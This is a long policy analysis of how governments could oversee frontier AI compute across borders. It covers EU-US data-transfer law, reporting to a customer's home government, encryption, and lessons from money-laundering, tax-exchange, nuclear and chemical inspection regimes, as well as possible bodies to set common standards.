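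The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000 after 15 years and its successor, the Privacy Shield of 2016, after four, both following complaints by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. EU law requires that personal data sent abroad have protection "essentially equivalent" to what it has in the EU. The court found that US surveillance law gave agencies too much access to Europeans' data and gave Europeans no adequate way to challenge that access in court.

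The Commission adopted the third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, on July 10, 2023. It covered more than 3,700 organizations by November 2026. To meet the court's objections, President Biden had created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, enforces American companies' privacy promises.

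The framework has survived one legal challenge so far. Wery (2025) reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* that in September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a case brought by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. Latombe had argued that the review court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorization. His appeal was still pending before the Court of Justice in November 2026, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

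On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. This created a new problem because the EU's treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC. In July, the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to review the framework. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting another challenge, but he had not filed it by November 19.

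American and European officials replied that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission added that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access, and that companies could use other legal tools, such as standard contract clauses.

This is a reasonable defense of ordinary business transfers, but compute reports are a form of government access. The weak point for such access is the review court, which noyb describes as an executive body whose independence rests on an order that President Trump could change at any time. Standard clauses don't remove that weakness, because companies that use them must still consider whether US law undermines the protection. The framework also doesn't protect trade secrets, since it covers only personal data.

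### Reporting to the customer's own government

The US could avoid some of these conflicts through agreements with its allies that let providers report to the customer's own government, as Heim and colleagues suggested.

In the French case, the provider would send a short notice about the run to a French authority, which would compare it with the developer's own account and ask for more if the figures differed. The authority would then tell the US government only what the agreement required, perhaps that a company under its supervision had trained a model above a threshold and had passed an identity check.

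This would keep the passports and logins out of Washington's routine reports. The French authority would have to follow the GDPR, and the developer could challenge its decisions in a French court. US law generally lets American providers give customer records to a foreign government, but not the contents of files.

France would need a law requiring the report, because the EU's AI Act doesn't require one from compute providers. Sending the provider's report to the Commission's AI Office might be simpler than creating a French system, because the office could compare it with the developer's notification and the Act's confidentiality clause would already bind the office.

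The US would have to trust the French authority's checks. France might be lenient with a developer it considers a national champion, just as the US might be with its own. The agreement could let either side ask for a second check on a specific run and require that both receive the results.

The arrangement works badly when the home government is hostile or involved in the project. If the customer were Chinese, the provider would report to the Chinese government, which might be funding the training run and would have little reason to tell the US. The US would probably learn of this rental anyway, because the remote-access rule requires a license for that many chips. For other customers from countries outside the agreement, the provider could report to the data center's host country, in this case Japan, which has legal authority over the site.

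If "home" means the place of registration, a developer can avoid supervision by setting up a shell subsidiary in a country that has no supervisor. The location of the ultimate parent's headquarters is a better test, and the US remote-access rule already uses it. But this test works only if the provider can find out who the parent is. If a customer names a false owner, the report would go to the wrong government.

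Some companies have no single parent. A joint venture might be 40% French, 35% American and 25% Emirati. Reporting to all three governments would expose its plans three times, while reporting only to France would give the other two less information than they might expect. The agreement could have the venture report to the country where its managers make decisions about training, and have that country send the others a short notice. The GDPR similarly gives a multinational company one lead regulator, based on its main establishment in the EU.

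Even for a French customer with a simple structure, this remedy changes only who receives the routine report. The American provider would still hold the underlying records, so American investigators and intelligence agencies could demand them under other laws.

### What an agreement would have to guarantee

The agreement would need rules for the information that France passed to Washington. The periods in the table are illustrative.

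| Safeguard | Possible rule in the French case |
|---|---|
| Purpose limit | US officials may use the report only to check AI safety duties and add up training runs across providers |
| Bar on other uses | No use for intelligence, trade negotiations or commercial advantage |
| Retention limit | Officials delete the report after two years unless it is part of an open case |
| Access log | The system records who opened the report and why, and French auditors can inspect the log |
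| Notice | The developer learns within 30 days that the US received the report, unless a judge approves a delay |
| Appeal | The developer can ask an independent court to correct or delete the information |
| Penalties for leaks | Officials face prosecution, and the developer can claim compensation |

The purpose limit would force governments to decide whether safety regulators may tip off export-control officials. Companies with something to hide will give worse information if tip-offs are allowed, but a ban might require a regulator to keep quiet about evidence of smuggling. A possible compromise is to let the regulator refer a specific suspected crime to investigators, who would then need their own legal order to obtain the records.

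The ban on intelligence use would be the hardest to guarantee. Each legislature would need to write it into domestic law, because a diplomatic promise does not repeal Section 702 or China's intelligence law. Congress has done this for individual answers to the US census, which other agencies generally may not use. Even then, the ban would protect the regulator's copy of the records but not necessarily the provider's. A foreign government might also be unable to tell whether an intelligence agency had secretly broken the ban.

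Access logs and outside audits would make misuse by ordinary officials easier to detect, but they would not stop someone with an authorized login from memorizing a few important numbers. Prosecution might deter that official, but it could not undo the leak once a competitor learned when the developer started its largest run. France's most practical sanction would be to stop sending reports. The agreement would therefore be safer if it kept the original record in France and gave Washington only a short answer.

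The appeal should also be based on legislation, because the uncertainty over the Data Protection Review Court shows the danger of relying on an executive order. A later legislature could still change the law, so the agreement should automatically suspend sharing if either side removes a safeguard.

### Can encryption defeat a government order?

Heim and colleagues also proposed confidential computing, which keeps code and data in protected areas of a chip, to prevent governments from compelling providers to hand over sensitive data. This could work well for a stored model. If the French developer encrypted the weights and kept the only key in Paris, the provider could obey an American warrant by handing over a file that investigators could not read. The CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make a provider decrypt data.

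How well encryption protects the weights depends on who controls the key. If the provider manages it, the government could demand the key as well as the file. If the developer has an office in the US, an American court might also order it to produce the weights. Encryption protects less during training, because the chips must decrypt the data to work on it, and attackers have broken into chips' protected areas before.

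A government could also press the provider or chip maker to weaken the protection. Attestation might reveal that the provider had changed the software, but it would be less useful if the company that signs approved software was cooperating with the government. US law remains unsettled on whether the government can force companies to help in this way. In 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but dropped the case after finding another way in.

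Encryption does not hide the customer's identity, payments, number of chips or hours of use, because the provider needs this information to run its business. Power use and network traffic may also remain visible. These are largely the same facts that a compute report would contain. The provider can reduce the exposure by deleting detailed readings after each check and keeping staff names separate from usage records. However, it generally has to keep invoices for years for tax and accounting, so the customer has to rely on the law to keep them confidential.

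## What do financial and weapons inspection rules show?

In other fields, governments already check sensitive activity in each other's territory. Banks report suspicious customers under common rules, tax authorities exchange account records, and international inspectors visit nuclear and chemical plants. Scientists have also built devices meant to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Proposals for compute oversight draw mainly on how these systems are meant to work, but how the systems have worked in practice is a better guide to what such designs achieve.

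### Anti-money-laundering rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight drug money, publishes 40 recommendations that are the global standard. The recommendations are not a treaty, so each government passes its own laws requiring banks to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions to a national agency. Heim and colleagues cite this system, along with airlines' passenger checks, as a precedent for using private companies as regulatory intermediaries.

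FATF relies on peer pressure. Experts from other countries study a country's laws and visit it, and the country must prove that its system works, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. FATF's *grey list* (2026) included 22 jurisdictions in June. In October, FATF removed four of them and kept Iran, North Korea and Burma on its stricter "black list", according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

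The evaluators judge the national system, so they don't need a copy of every bank's customer files. Those files stay with the banks and the national agency. Banks generally may not tell customers about a suspicious activity report. Records held by national agencies can still leak. In 2020, reporters obtained more than 2,500 documents from the US agency, mostly suspicious activity reports (Judge and Kashyap, 2024, *Anti-Money Laundering*). A US Treasury official later went to prison for giving such reports to a journalist.

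Anti-money-laundering laws have improved much faster than results. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But of the 120 countries it had evaluated, 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering, and only 10% supervised those businesses effectively. About half had adequate laws for identifying a company's real owners, but only 9% applied them effectively. The ownership problem would directly affect compute oversight, because providers need reliable ownership records to know who their customers are.

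Public listing by FATF seems to make governments act. By October 2024, FATF had named 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Leaving the list shows that a country completed the reforms, but it doesn't show that money laundering fell.

Critics say the anti-money-laundering system costs far more than it recovers. Ronald Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Judge and Kashyap cite estimates that authorities catch between 0.2% and 1.1% of illicit money. They also cite a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, that put compliance costs at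 $274 billion in 2022. The capture rates all depend on guesses about how much criminal money exists, and they leave out crimes that the rules deter.

Bank reports help investigators. More than 87% of the cases that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). That doesn't show how many cases depended on the filing, since banks filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024 alone.

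Routine reports are less useful. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and they filed about 167 million of these reports in ten years. Police and other agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through the main database, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the GAO, Congress's auditor. The threshold has not changed since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and at that level banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. Fixed compute thresholds would also go out of date, probably much faster.

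GAO studied 11 American institutions and found that identity checks and reporting each made up more than a quarter of compliance costs, and that smaller banks paid proportionally more, according to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Compute oversight should produce far fewer reports, but a small provider with one frontier developer as a customer would still have to set up the whole procedure.

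### When banks drop customers

A bank can also reduce its risk by refusing whole groups of customers instead of judging each one, which FATF calls de-risking. The best evidence concerns correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) found that the number of active correspondents fell by 20% from 2011 to 2018. In countries that FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk, the decline was about 20 percentage points greater. Shorter periods on the monitoring list had little or no effect.

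Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on the rules. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) concluded that profitability was the main cause, though FATF was assessing the effects of its own standards. In a survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40% of banks said they had ended relationships because of changes in business strategy, and 22% because of compliance or reputation. Nance and Tsingou's *Blame Game* argues that banks blamed the rules with little evidence and gained political leverage by withdrawing. The total value of cross-border payments rose by 22% while the number of relationships fell by a similar proportion. But the average country in Polynesia and the Caribbean lost about a third of its direct banking links to other countries.

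Compute providers might behave similarly. A provider that risks losing its chip supply if a customer turns out to have a hidden owner could refuse every small company from a suspect region. It could also exaggerate the cost of checks to get a rule weakened. A standard could reduce the incentive to drop customers by protecting providers that completed the specified checks but were deceived.

FATF's standards have also given some governments an excuse for repression. Its 2021 review found that countries had justified restrictions on charities as "FATF compliance", sometimes intentionally. FATF introduced a procedure for such problems only in 2025, according to MONEYVAL's *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*. A government could misuse compute checks in the same way, for example to demand files on a company that hosts a dissident website. A compute standard would therefore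 need a complaints procedure from the start.

RUSI's *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion* reports that pressure to leave the grey list can itself raise compliance costs and encourage banks to drop customers, though RUSI found no consistent quantitative evidence of an effect on access to banking. FATF (2024) changed its criteria to spare most of the poorest countries from listing, and expects this could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

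The banking analogy is weakest for the most powerful countries. FATF can put pressure on a small country because banks elsewhere may treat that country as risky, but it has much less influence over the United States. In 2016, its evaluators identified the lack of accurate information about who owns companies as a major American weakness. Congress then ordered the Treasury to build an ownership database, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to it. The US has never been on FATF's grey list. A compute standard enforced the same way might constrain Malaysia but leave the US and China, home to the leading developers, largely free to ignore it.

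### Tax-information exchange

In 2010, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find Americans' undeclared accounts abroad. Foreign banks had to report their American customers or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Many banks couldn't comply because their countries' laws prohibited sending customer records to a foreign government.

The US got around this with agreements that now cover more than 110 jurisdictions. Under the most common type, a French bank reports to the French tax authority, which passes the information to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The bank deals only with its own government, and French law can authorize each step.

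The OECD's Common Reporting Standard, approved in 2014, extended this approach to more than 100 jurisdictions, though not the United States. Banks identify each customer's country of tax residence. They report the customer's name, tax number, balance and income to their own government, which sends the data to the government of that country. In 2023, governments exchanged information on about 134 million accounts holding nearly €12 trillion.

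Governments encrypt the data in transit and may generally use them only for tax purposes. Before a country can receive data, experts from other countries review its confidentiality laws and computer security. A country that fails the review can still send data but doesn't receive any. Members can suspend exchanges after a serious breach.

In 2019, a hacker stole records on more than 5 million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, including some that other countries had sent. Switzerland withheld its data from Bulgaria that year. This limited further losses, but nobody could retrieve the stolen files.

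There is good evidence that exchanging tax data reduces offshore tax evasion. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that such evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in a decade. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that the standard reduced foreign deposits in tax havens by 11.5%, but that some money appeared to move to the United States, which had not adopted it. One large country outside a common standard can therefore attract the customers the standard was meant to cover.

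FATCA's results are less clear. A US voluntary disclosure program and related measures brought in more than $11 billion from over 100,000 taxpayers, according to Judge and Kashyap, but the program began in 2009, before FATCA. In 2018, the Treasury's tax inspector general found that about half of foreign banks' reports lacked a valid taxpayer number, which made them hard to match with tax returns. Compute records without a common company identifier would also be hard to match.

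For compute, governments could copy the reporting route, the standard form and the advance confidentiality reviews. In the earlier example of a French developer using a Japanese data center, the provider would report to Japan, and Japan would inform France. The provider would not have to decide whether a foreign government should receive the information. But an agreement between governments doesn't settle every privacy dispute. Belgium's data protection authority ruled in 2023 that FATCA transfers broke the GDPR. A court annulled that decision, and the authority reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

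Tax authorities have a financial motive that compute regulators may lack. France wants to find a French resident's hidden account because it can tax the income, but it gains no revenue from learning that its leading AI developer has broken a safety rule.

### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country declares its facilities and how much material each one holds. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

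Under the standard agreement, the IAEA should collect only the information it needs and protect commercial secrets. A country can reject individual inspectors. It can also show inspectors especially sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of sending copies. Compute inspectors could similarly examine a data center's network plan on site, so that the plan never entered an international database.

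The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out similar checks for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. The OPCW has classification levels for confidential information and a commission for disputes about leaks. Before the pandemic, it inspected about 240 industrial sites a year.

Both systems allow **managed access**, which lets a site hide what inspectors don't need to see. Under the chemical convention's rules for short-notice inspections, a site can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. A site that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is following the rules.

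Inspectors could count the chips in randomly chosen rows of a data center without seeing what any chip was running, while the operator kept customers' names covered and screens switched off. If 20 of 100 rows contained undeclared chips, inspectors who checked ten rows would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 20.

The chemical convention has a strong record on declared weapons. Its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stockpiles by July 2023. Undeclared weapons are harder to police. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later attributed several chemical attacks to its forces. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but no member has ever demanded one.

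The IAEA has also had trouble detecting undeclared sites. Before 1991, it regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities but missed a secret weapons program. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 countries have adopted it. A compute scheme that inspected only registered data centers would have the weakness that Iraq exploited.

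Inspections can also become a cover for spying. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Hackers target inspectors too. In 2018, the Netherlands caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby, and expelled them. Managed access reduces what a spy or hacker can gain by limiting the information inspectors collect.

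Harack and colleagues draw hope from arms control, noting that new ways of checking missiles widened political options late in the Cold War and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. They conclude that AI agreements resembling older deals on sensitive technology, such as civilian nuclear energy, are about as verifiable as those deals were. But they regard rules about what computers may calculate as a fundamentally new problem.

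Nuclear work leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles from enrichment that took place years earlier. But a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks like any other chip, so the operator has to create reliable records during training. The US and China are among the five countries that the nuclear treaty allows to keep weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections only at sites they offer. Politically, the chemical convention is a closer precedent because both countries accept its routine inspections, although the US law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

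### Devices that answer yes or no

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some warheads. The inspecting country wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. The country that owns the warhead wants to hide its design, which a detailed radiation measurement could reveal.

An **information barrier** puts the detector and a simple computer inside a shielded box. The computer might check whether an inspected object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium, and whether the plutonium is weapons-grade. The inspector sees only a green or red light. The measurement never leaves the box, and the device erases it afterward.

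Yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors can keep changing the question. Ten answers about whether the mass is above different thresholds could narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range, so both sides have to fix the questions in advance. The same is true of questions about the size of a training run.

The owner fears that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspector fears that a hidden switch turns the light green for a dummy warhead. The owner therefore won't let a box built by the inspector near a warhead, and the inspector has little reason to believe the light on a box built by the owner. The inspector also can't take the box apart after the test, because the owner wants to keep it in case it contains traces of secret information.

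One solution is to build ten identical boxes. The inspector chooses one at random for the test and takes the other nine home to examine. If the owner has altered only one, the inspector has a 10% chance of choosing it for the test. To be sure that the test uses an altered box, the owner has to alter all ten, and the inspector can then find the change in the other nine. This works only if the inspector can detect the change, which is much easier with simple electronics. Kütt and Glaser (2019) built a measuring device around a 1970s processor of the kind used in early Apple computers, partly because someone hiding a flaw in such an old chip could hardly have anticipated this use.

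*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes another solution, which avoids electronics. Neutrons pass through the warhead into detectors that the owner has preloaded with secret counts. If a real warhead would add 600 counts at one point and 200 at another, the owner preloads 400 and 800. Both points then show 1,000, and the inspector learns only that the total is right. A dummy would usually give a different total. To stop the owner from preloading counts that suit a dummy, the inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use on a trusted reference warhead and which to use on the object under test. Researchers later demonstrated the method with metal cubes in place of warheads.

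No treaty has used an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is real. The US, Russia and the IAEA worked on the idea from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a joint prototype, but neither project led to routine use. These projects support some features of the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose for AI, including joint design, simple parts and random selection. They also suggest that rival governments may not adopt a system just because a prototype works.

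A warhead test checks a few fixed properties of a physical object. An AI inspector may want to know whether a model passed a new safety test or whether its training data complied with a complicated rule. Checking these things takes modern chips and software that developers change constantly, so neither side could rely on a 1970s processor. The warhead precedent is therefore more useful for narrow devices like the network gateway than for AI chips.

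### How close is compute to these cases?

| Case | Shared interest | Parties | Ease of hiding | Pace of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Broad but uneven, since some countries profit from secrecy | More than 200 jurisdictions | Very easy, because criminal money looks like any other | Mostly slow, faster since cryptocurrency |
| Tax exchange | Strong for countries losing revenue | More than 100 jurisdictions | Harder than before, except in countries outside the system | Slow |
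| Nuclear safeguards | Strong for most countries | About 190 countries | Material is small, but producing it leaves traces | Slow |
| Chemical weapons | Strong, partly because few armies still want them | 193 countries | Fairly easy in ordinary chemical plants | Moderate |
| Warhead verification | Narrow, between rivals | Usually two countries | Easy without a measurement | Slow |
| Frontier AI compute | Mixed, because countries fear accidents but want the lead | A few countries have most of the compute | Large clusters are hard to hide, but their purpose is easy to hide | Very fast |

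Compute is in some ways easier to oversee. Eight kilograms of plutonium would fit in a coffee mug, while a frontier training run needs a large data center. An agreement among the few countries that make AI chips or host large clusters could cover most frontier training, and other countries could join later, as happened with FATF.

A greater difficulty is that shared interests are weaker in AI. Governments gave up chemical weapons after many armies had decided the weapons were of little use, and tax authorities gain revenue by cooperating. But governments and companies expect large benefits from being first in AI. They may agree to prevent accidents or keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, but neither goal requires them to reveal how close they are to their next model. A compute standard is more likely to succeed if it first covers facts needed for those limited goals.

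The pace of AI development would also strain any inspection system modeled on these regimes. FATF began its fourth round of evaluations in 2013 and had completed 120 of 205 by the end of 2021. FATF (2025) has since adopted evaluations of Belgium and Malaysia in a new round that gives more weight to results, and it plans a shorter cycle. At the recent rate of growth, the compute used to train leading language models would increase 125-fold in three years. A peer review of compute rules would have to be much faster, and experts would need authority to update thresholds and technical methods without renegotiating the whole agreement.

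## Who could set common standards, and what blocks agreement?

Common rules for compute need an organization to write and update them. Five routes are possible: formal standards bodies, the network of government AI institutes, agreements between two countries, a club of countries that controls access to chips, and a treaty with its own agency. By early December 2026, none appeared to have produced a published international method for counting compute, checking large customers or verifying AI workloads.

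| Route | Nearest result so far | What makes a country comply |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | General standards for attestation and data-center energy use | National laws or contracts that require the standard |
| AI institutes | Joint tests of AI models | Nothing, since participation is voluntary |
| Bilateral agreements | Security and reporting conditions on particular chip sales | The wish to keep receiving chips |
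| Chip club | Proposals | The threat of losing access to chips |
| Treaty and agency | Proposals | Treaty law and whatever penalties members agree on |

### Standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, and the US and China both take part. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organization should manage its AI systems. An auditor can certify that a company follows these procedures, but the standard doesn't cover how to count a training run or what a compute provider should record.

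Two other ISO/IEC standards are closer to what compute oversight needs. One describes the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can sign statements about the software a computer has started. The other defines power usage effectiveness, which is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. An industry group introduced that ratio in 2007, ISO and IEC published a standard for it in 2016, and the EU now uses it as an indicator for data centers. So rivals can agree on how to measure something without agreeing on a limit, but a compute standard that took nine years would be out of date by the time it was published.

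One quicker way is for an industry group to write a specification and submit it to ISO and IEC for a vote, as the companies behind the Trusted Platform Module did. The 2015 version of that standard lets manufacturers choose between cryptographic methods, including Chinese national ones. A standard for attesting AI workloads could offer the same choice, so that no country would have to rely on a rival's cryptography.

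Politics affects standards committees. In 2018, ISO delegates rejected two encryption methods from the US National Security Agency for a planned standard. Experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all friendly to the US, had suspected that the agency knew how to break them. A compute standard is likely to face similar suspicion if its main author is a government with large intelligence agencies.

Standards can also protect powerful companies. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for ISO-like standards for AI but warn that established companies can tie the standards to their own tools or make compliance too expensive for small companies and poorer countries. They recommend open specifications, free example software and help putting the standard into practice.

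One proposal is a machine-readable "nutrition label" for AI systems that covers bias, energy use and the origin of training data. It has no field for compute, but its rules for energy could be adapted. A developer would have to report the energy used in the final training run and could add the energy used in experiments in optional fields. If a model was trained to imitate another (distillation), its label would link to the other model's label. A compute record built this way would let each government count what its own law covers, even if governments disagree about distillation or abandoned runs.

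Wasi and colleagues also explain how such a format could spread without a treaty. Software companies now commonly supply lists of the components in their products because a US executive order and later government purchasing rules called for them. Governments that rent AI chips could similarly ask providers to keep records in a common format.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments, so poorer countries have a formal vote. Its data center standards mainly cover energy and the environment. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission asked them mainly for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. Neither effort appears to include a method for compute accounting.

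The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a form for developers to document how much compute they used in training and how they measured it. Other countries could adopt the form with few changes. But only developers fill it in, and compute providers have no matching form.

### The UN, the G7 and the OECD

These organizations can give a standard political support, but none of their statements in 2026 appears to set rules for compute reporting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's paper on verification is the most relevant UN document, though its advice doesn't bind governments. In 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military uses.

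The G7's main instrument is a voluntary 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI. The OECD runs a reporting system in which companies describe how they follow the code, but they don't have to disclose the size of their training runs. The OECD has also developed a way to measure each country's public cloud capacity for AI. This helps governments plan investment, but it doesn't show who is using the chips.

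A newer document shows how far experts from China and Western countries can agree. The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in 2026. A Cambridge researcher was one of the project's three leaders, and contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and the French nonprofit SaferAI. They assessed 24 countries and found that most had suitable institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

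A World Internet Conference document calls for countries to coordinate verification so that they can check, compare and follow up on safety commitments. But it defines frontier AI by what a model can do, "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute", and it doesn't represent the official position of any contributor or government. The document is evidence that verification is an acceptable subject in Beijing, but it doesn't show that China would accept reports on its data centers.

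### Government AI institutes

Ten founding members, including the US, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024. A year later, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested the same AI models together to find out why different teams get different results. They do not appear to have run similar joint tests of compute accounting or workload classification.

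The network would be a good place to start because the problem is similar. If two institutes count the same training run differently, they need to know whether the chips, the software or the definitions caused the difference. The institutes also employ people who understand the technology, and the British one has already tried confidential computing with Anthropic.

The network has no power over companies, however, and most of its members are not regulators. China was not a founding member. The US institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and now concentrates more on standards and national security. That mission might include a technical project on how to count computing operations, but probably not a plan for worldwide reporting.

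Smaller groups can act without waiting for every member. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in November that a "coalition of the willing" should take such work as far as possible. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Teo cited a proposal by Singapore, Norway and Finland on issues such as reporting AI safety incidents. The three countries could test a compute record in the same way, but few frontier training runs take place there.

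### Agreements between two countries

The best-known bilateral model involves G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 under a binding assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, that commits both companies to rules on trade, security and responsible AI. In November 2025, the US allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. Humain, a Saudi company, got the same allowance.

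These agreements have moved faster than any standards body, and the supplier can stop deliveries if the buyer breaks the rules. They also let each side negotiate over its own secrets. But the full terms do not appear to be public, so other governments can't copy them or judge how well they work. The obligations are also one-sided, because American data centers don't report to the Emirates.

If 20 countries each wanted a bilateral agreement with every other, they would need 190 agreements. A provider with data centers in all 20 might face many slightly different reporting systems. Governments could avoid much of this by attaching the same technical annex to every agreement, with common definitions and a common record, even if the political terms differed.

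### A club that controls chips

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organization certify countries, not individual companies. It would check whether a country's AI laws met an agreed standard and whether the country enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would make chip sales the main incentive. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI.

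If access to chips depended on meeting the standard, a country that ignored the rules would lose that access. Standards bodies and AI institutes can't impose such a penalty. Countries would also know how to qualify, since a government that met the standard would get chips whether or not the US liked its other policies.

A country gains from joining the club only if the extra value of the club's chips over the next-best supply exceeds the cost of the rules. Suppose a country expects $10 billion of data-center business with the club's chips and $4 billion with other chips, and the rules would cost it $2 billion in checks and lost customers. Joining would leave it $4 billion better off. If other chips improved enough to support $8 billion of business, that advantage would disappear.

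The club therefore needs lasting control of supply, and the evidence on that is mixed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy with a license, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, a club could have leverage over most countries for years, but less over China, which is already forgoing some chips it could buy.

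Other countries may also look for alternatives. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, then withdrew the remarks. The episode suggests that Malaysia saw some value in a second supplier but did not want to risk its access to the first.

A club led by the US would have trouble disciplining it. If the US failed an inspection, the other members would have to cut off its chip supply. Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes essential equipment, so they could do this in theory, but Taiwan depends on American military support, and Nvidia and several other leading chip designers are American. If the club could punish Malaysia but not the US, it would have the same main weakness as the Financial Action Task Force.

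### The November rule as a test of the club

The US remote-access rule of November 2026 uses access to chips as leverage, but there is no shared standard for other countries to meet. In a club like the one Trager and colleagues proposed, access to chips would depend on how well the host country supervised its data centers. The US rule instead exempts American companies from the extra license requirement for countries such as Malaysia.

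BIS, the US export-control agency, says the rule is meant to promote American technology for legitimate business while preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions. Malaysia and Singapore could accept that purpose, but the US alone decides what counts as legitimate, and there is no agreed test that would free Malaysian and Singaporean companies from the license requirement.

U.S. partners appear to have some influence, since the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies", according to Morrison Foerster. But that rule gave governments almost everywhere the same reason to complain, while the November rule's extra license requirement affects only five countries, which may find it harder to resist.

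The US could make the rule more like a club by extending the exemption to any operator that passes a published audit. In 2024, BIS created a program that let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. A jointly written version could let auditors from both countries check identity records and chip counts. American companies would have to pass the same audit to keep their exemption, which would probably be the hardest part to win approval for in Washington.

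### What do Malaysia and Singapore want?

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The day before the rule took effect, the government was still seeking clarification from the US. It planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once Washington officially told it the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

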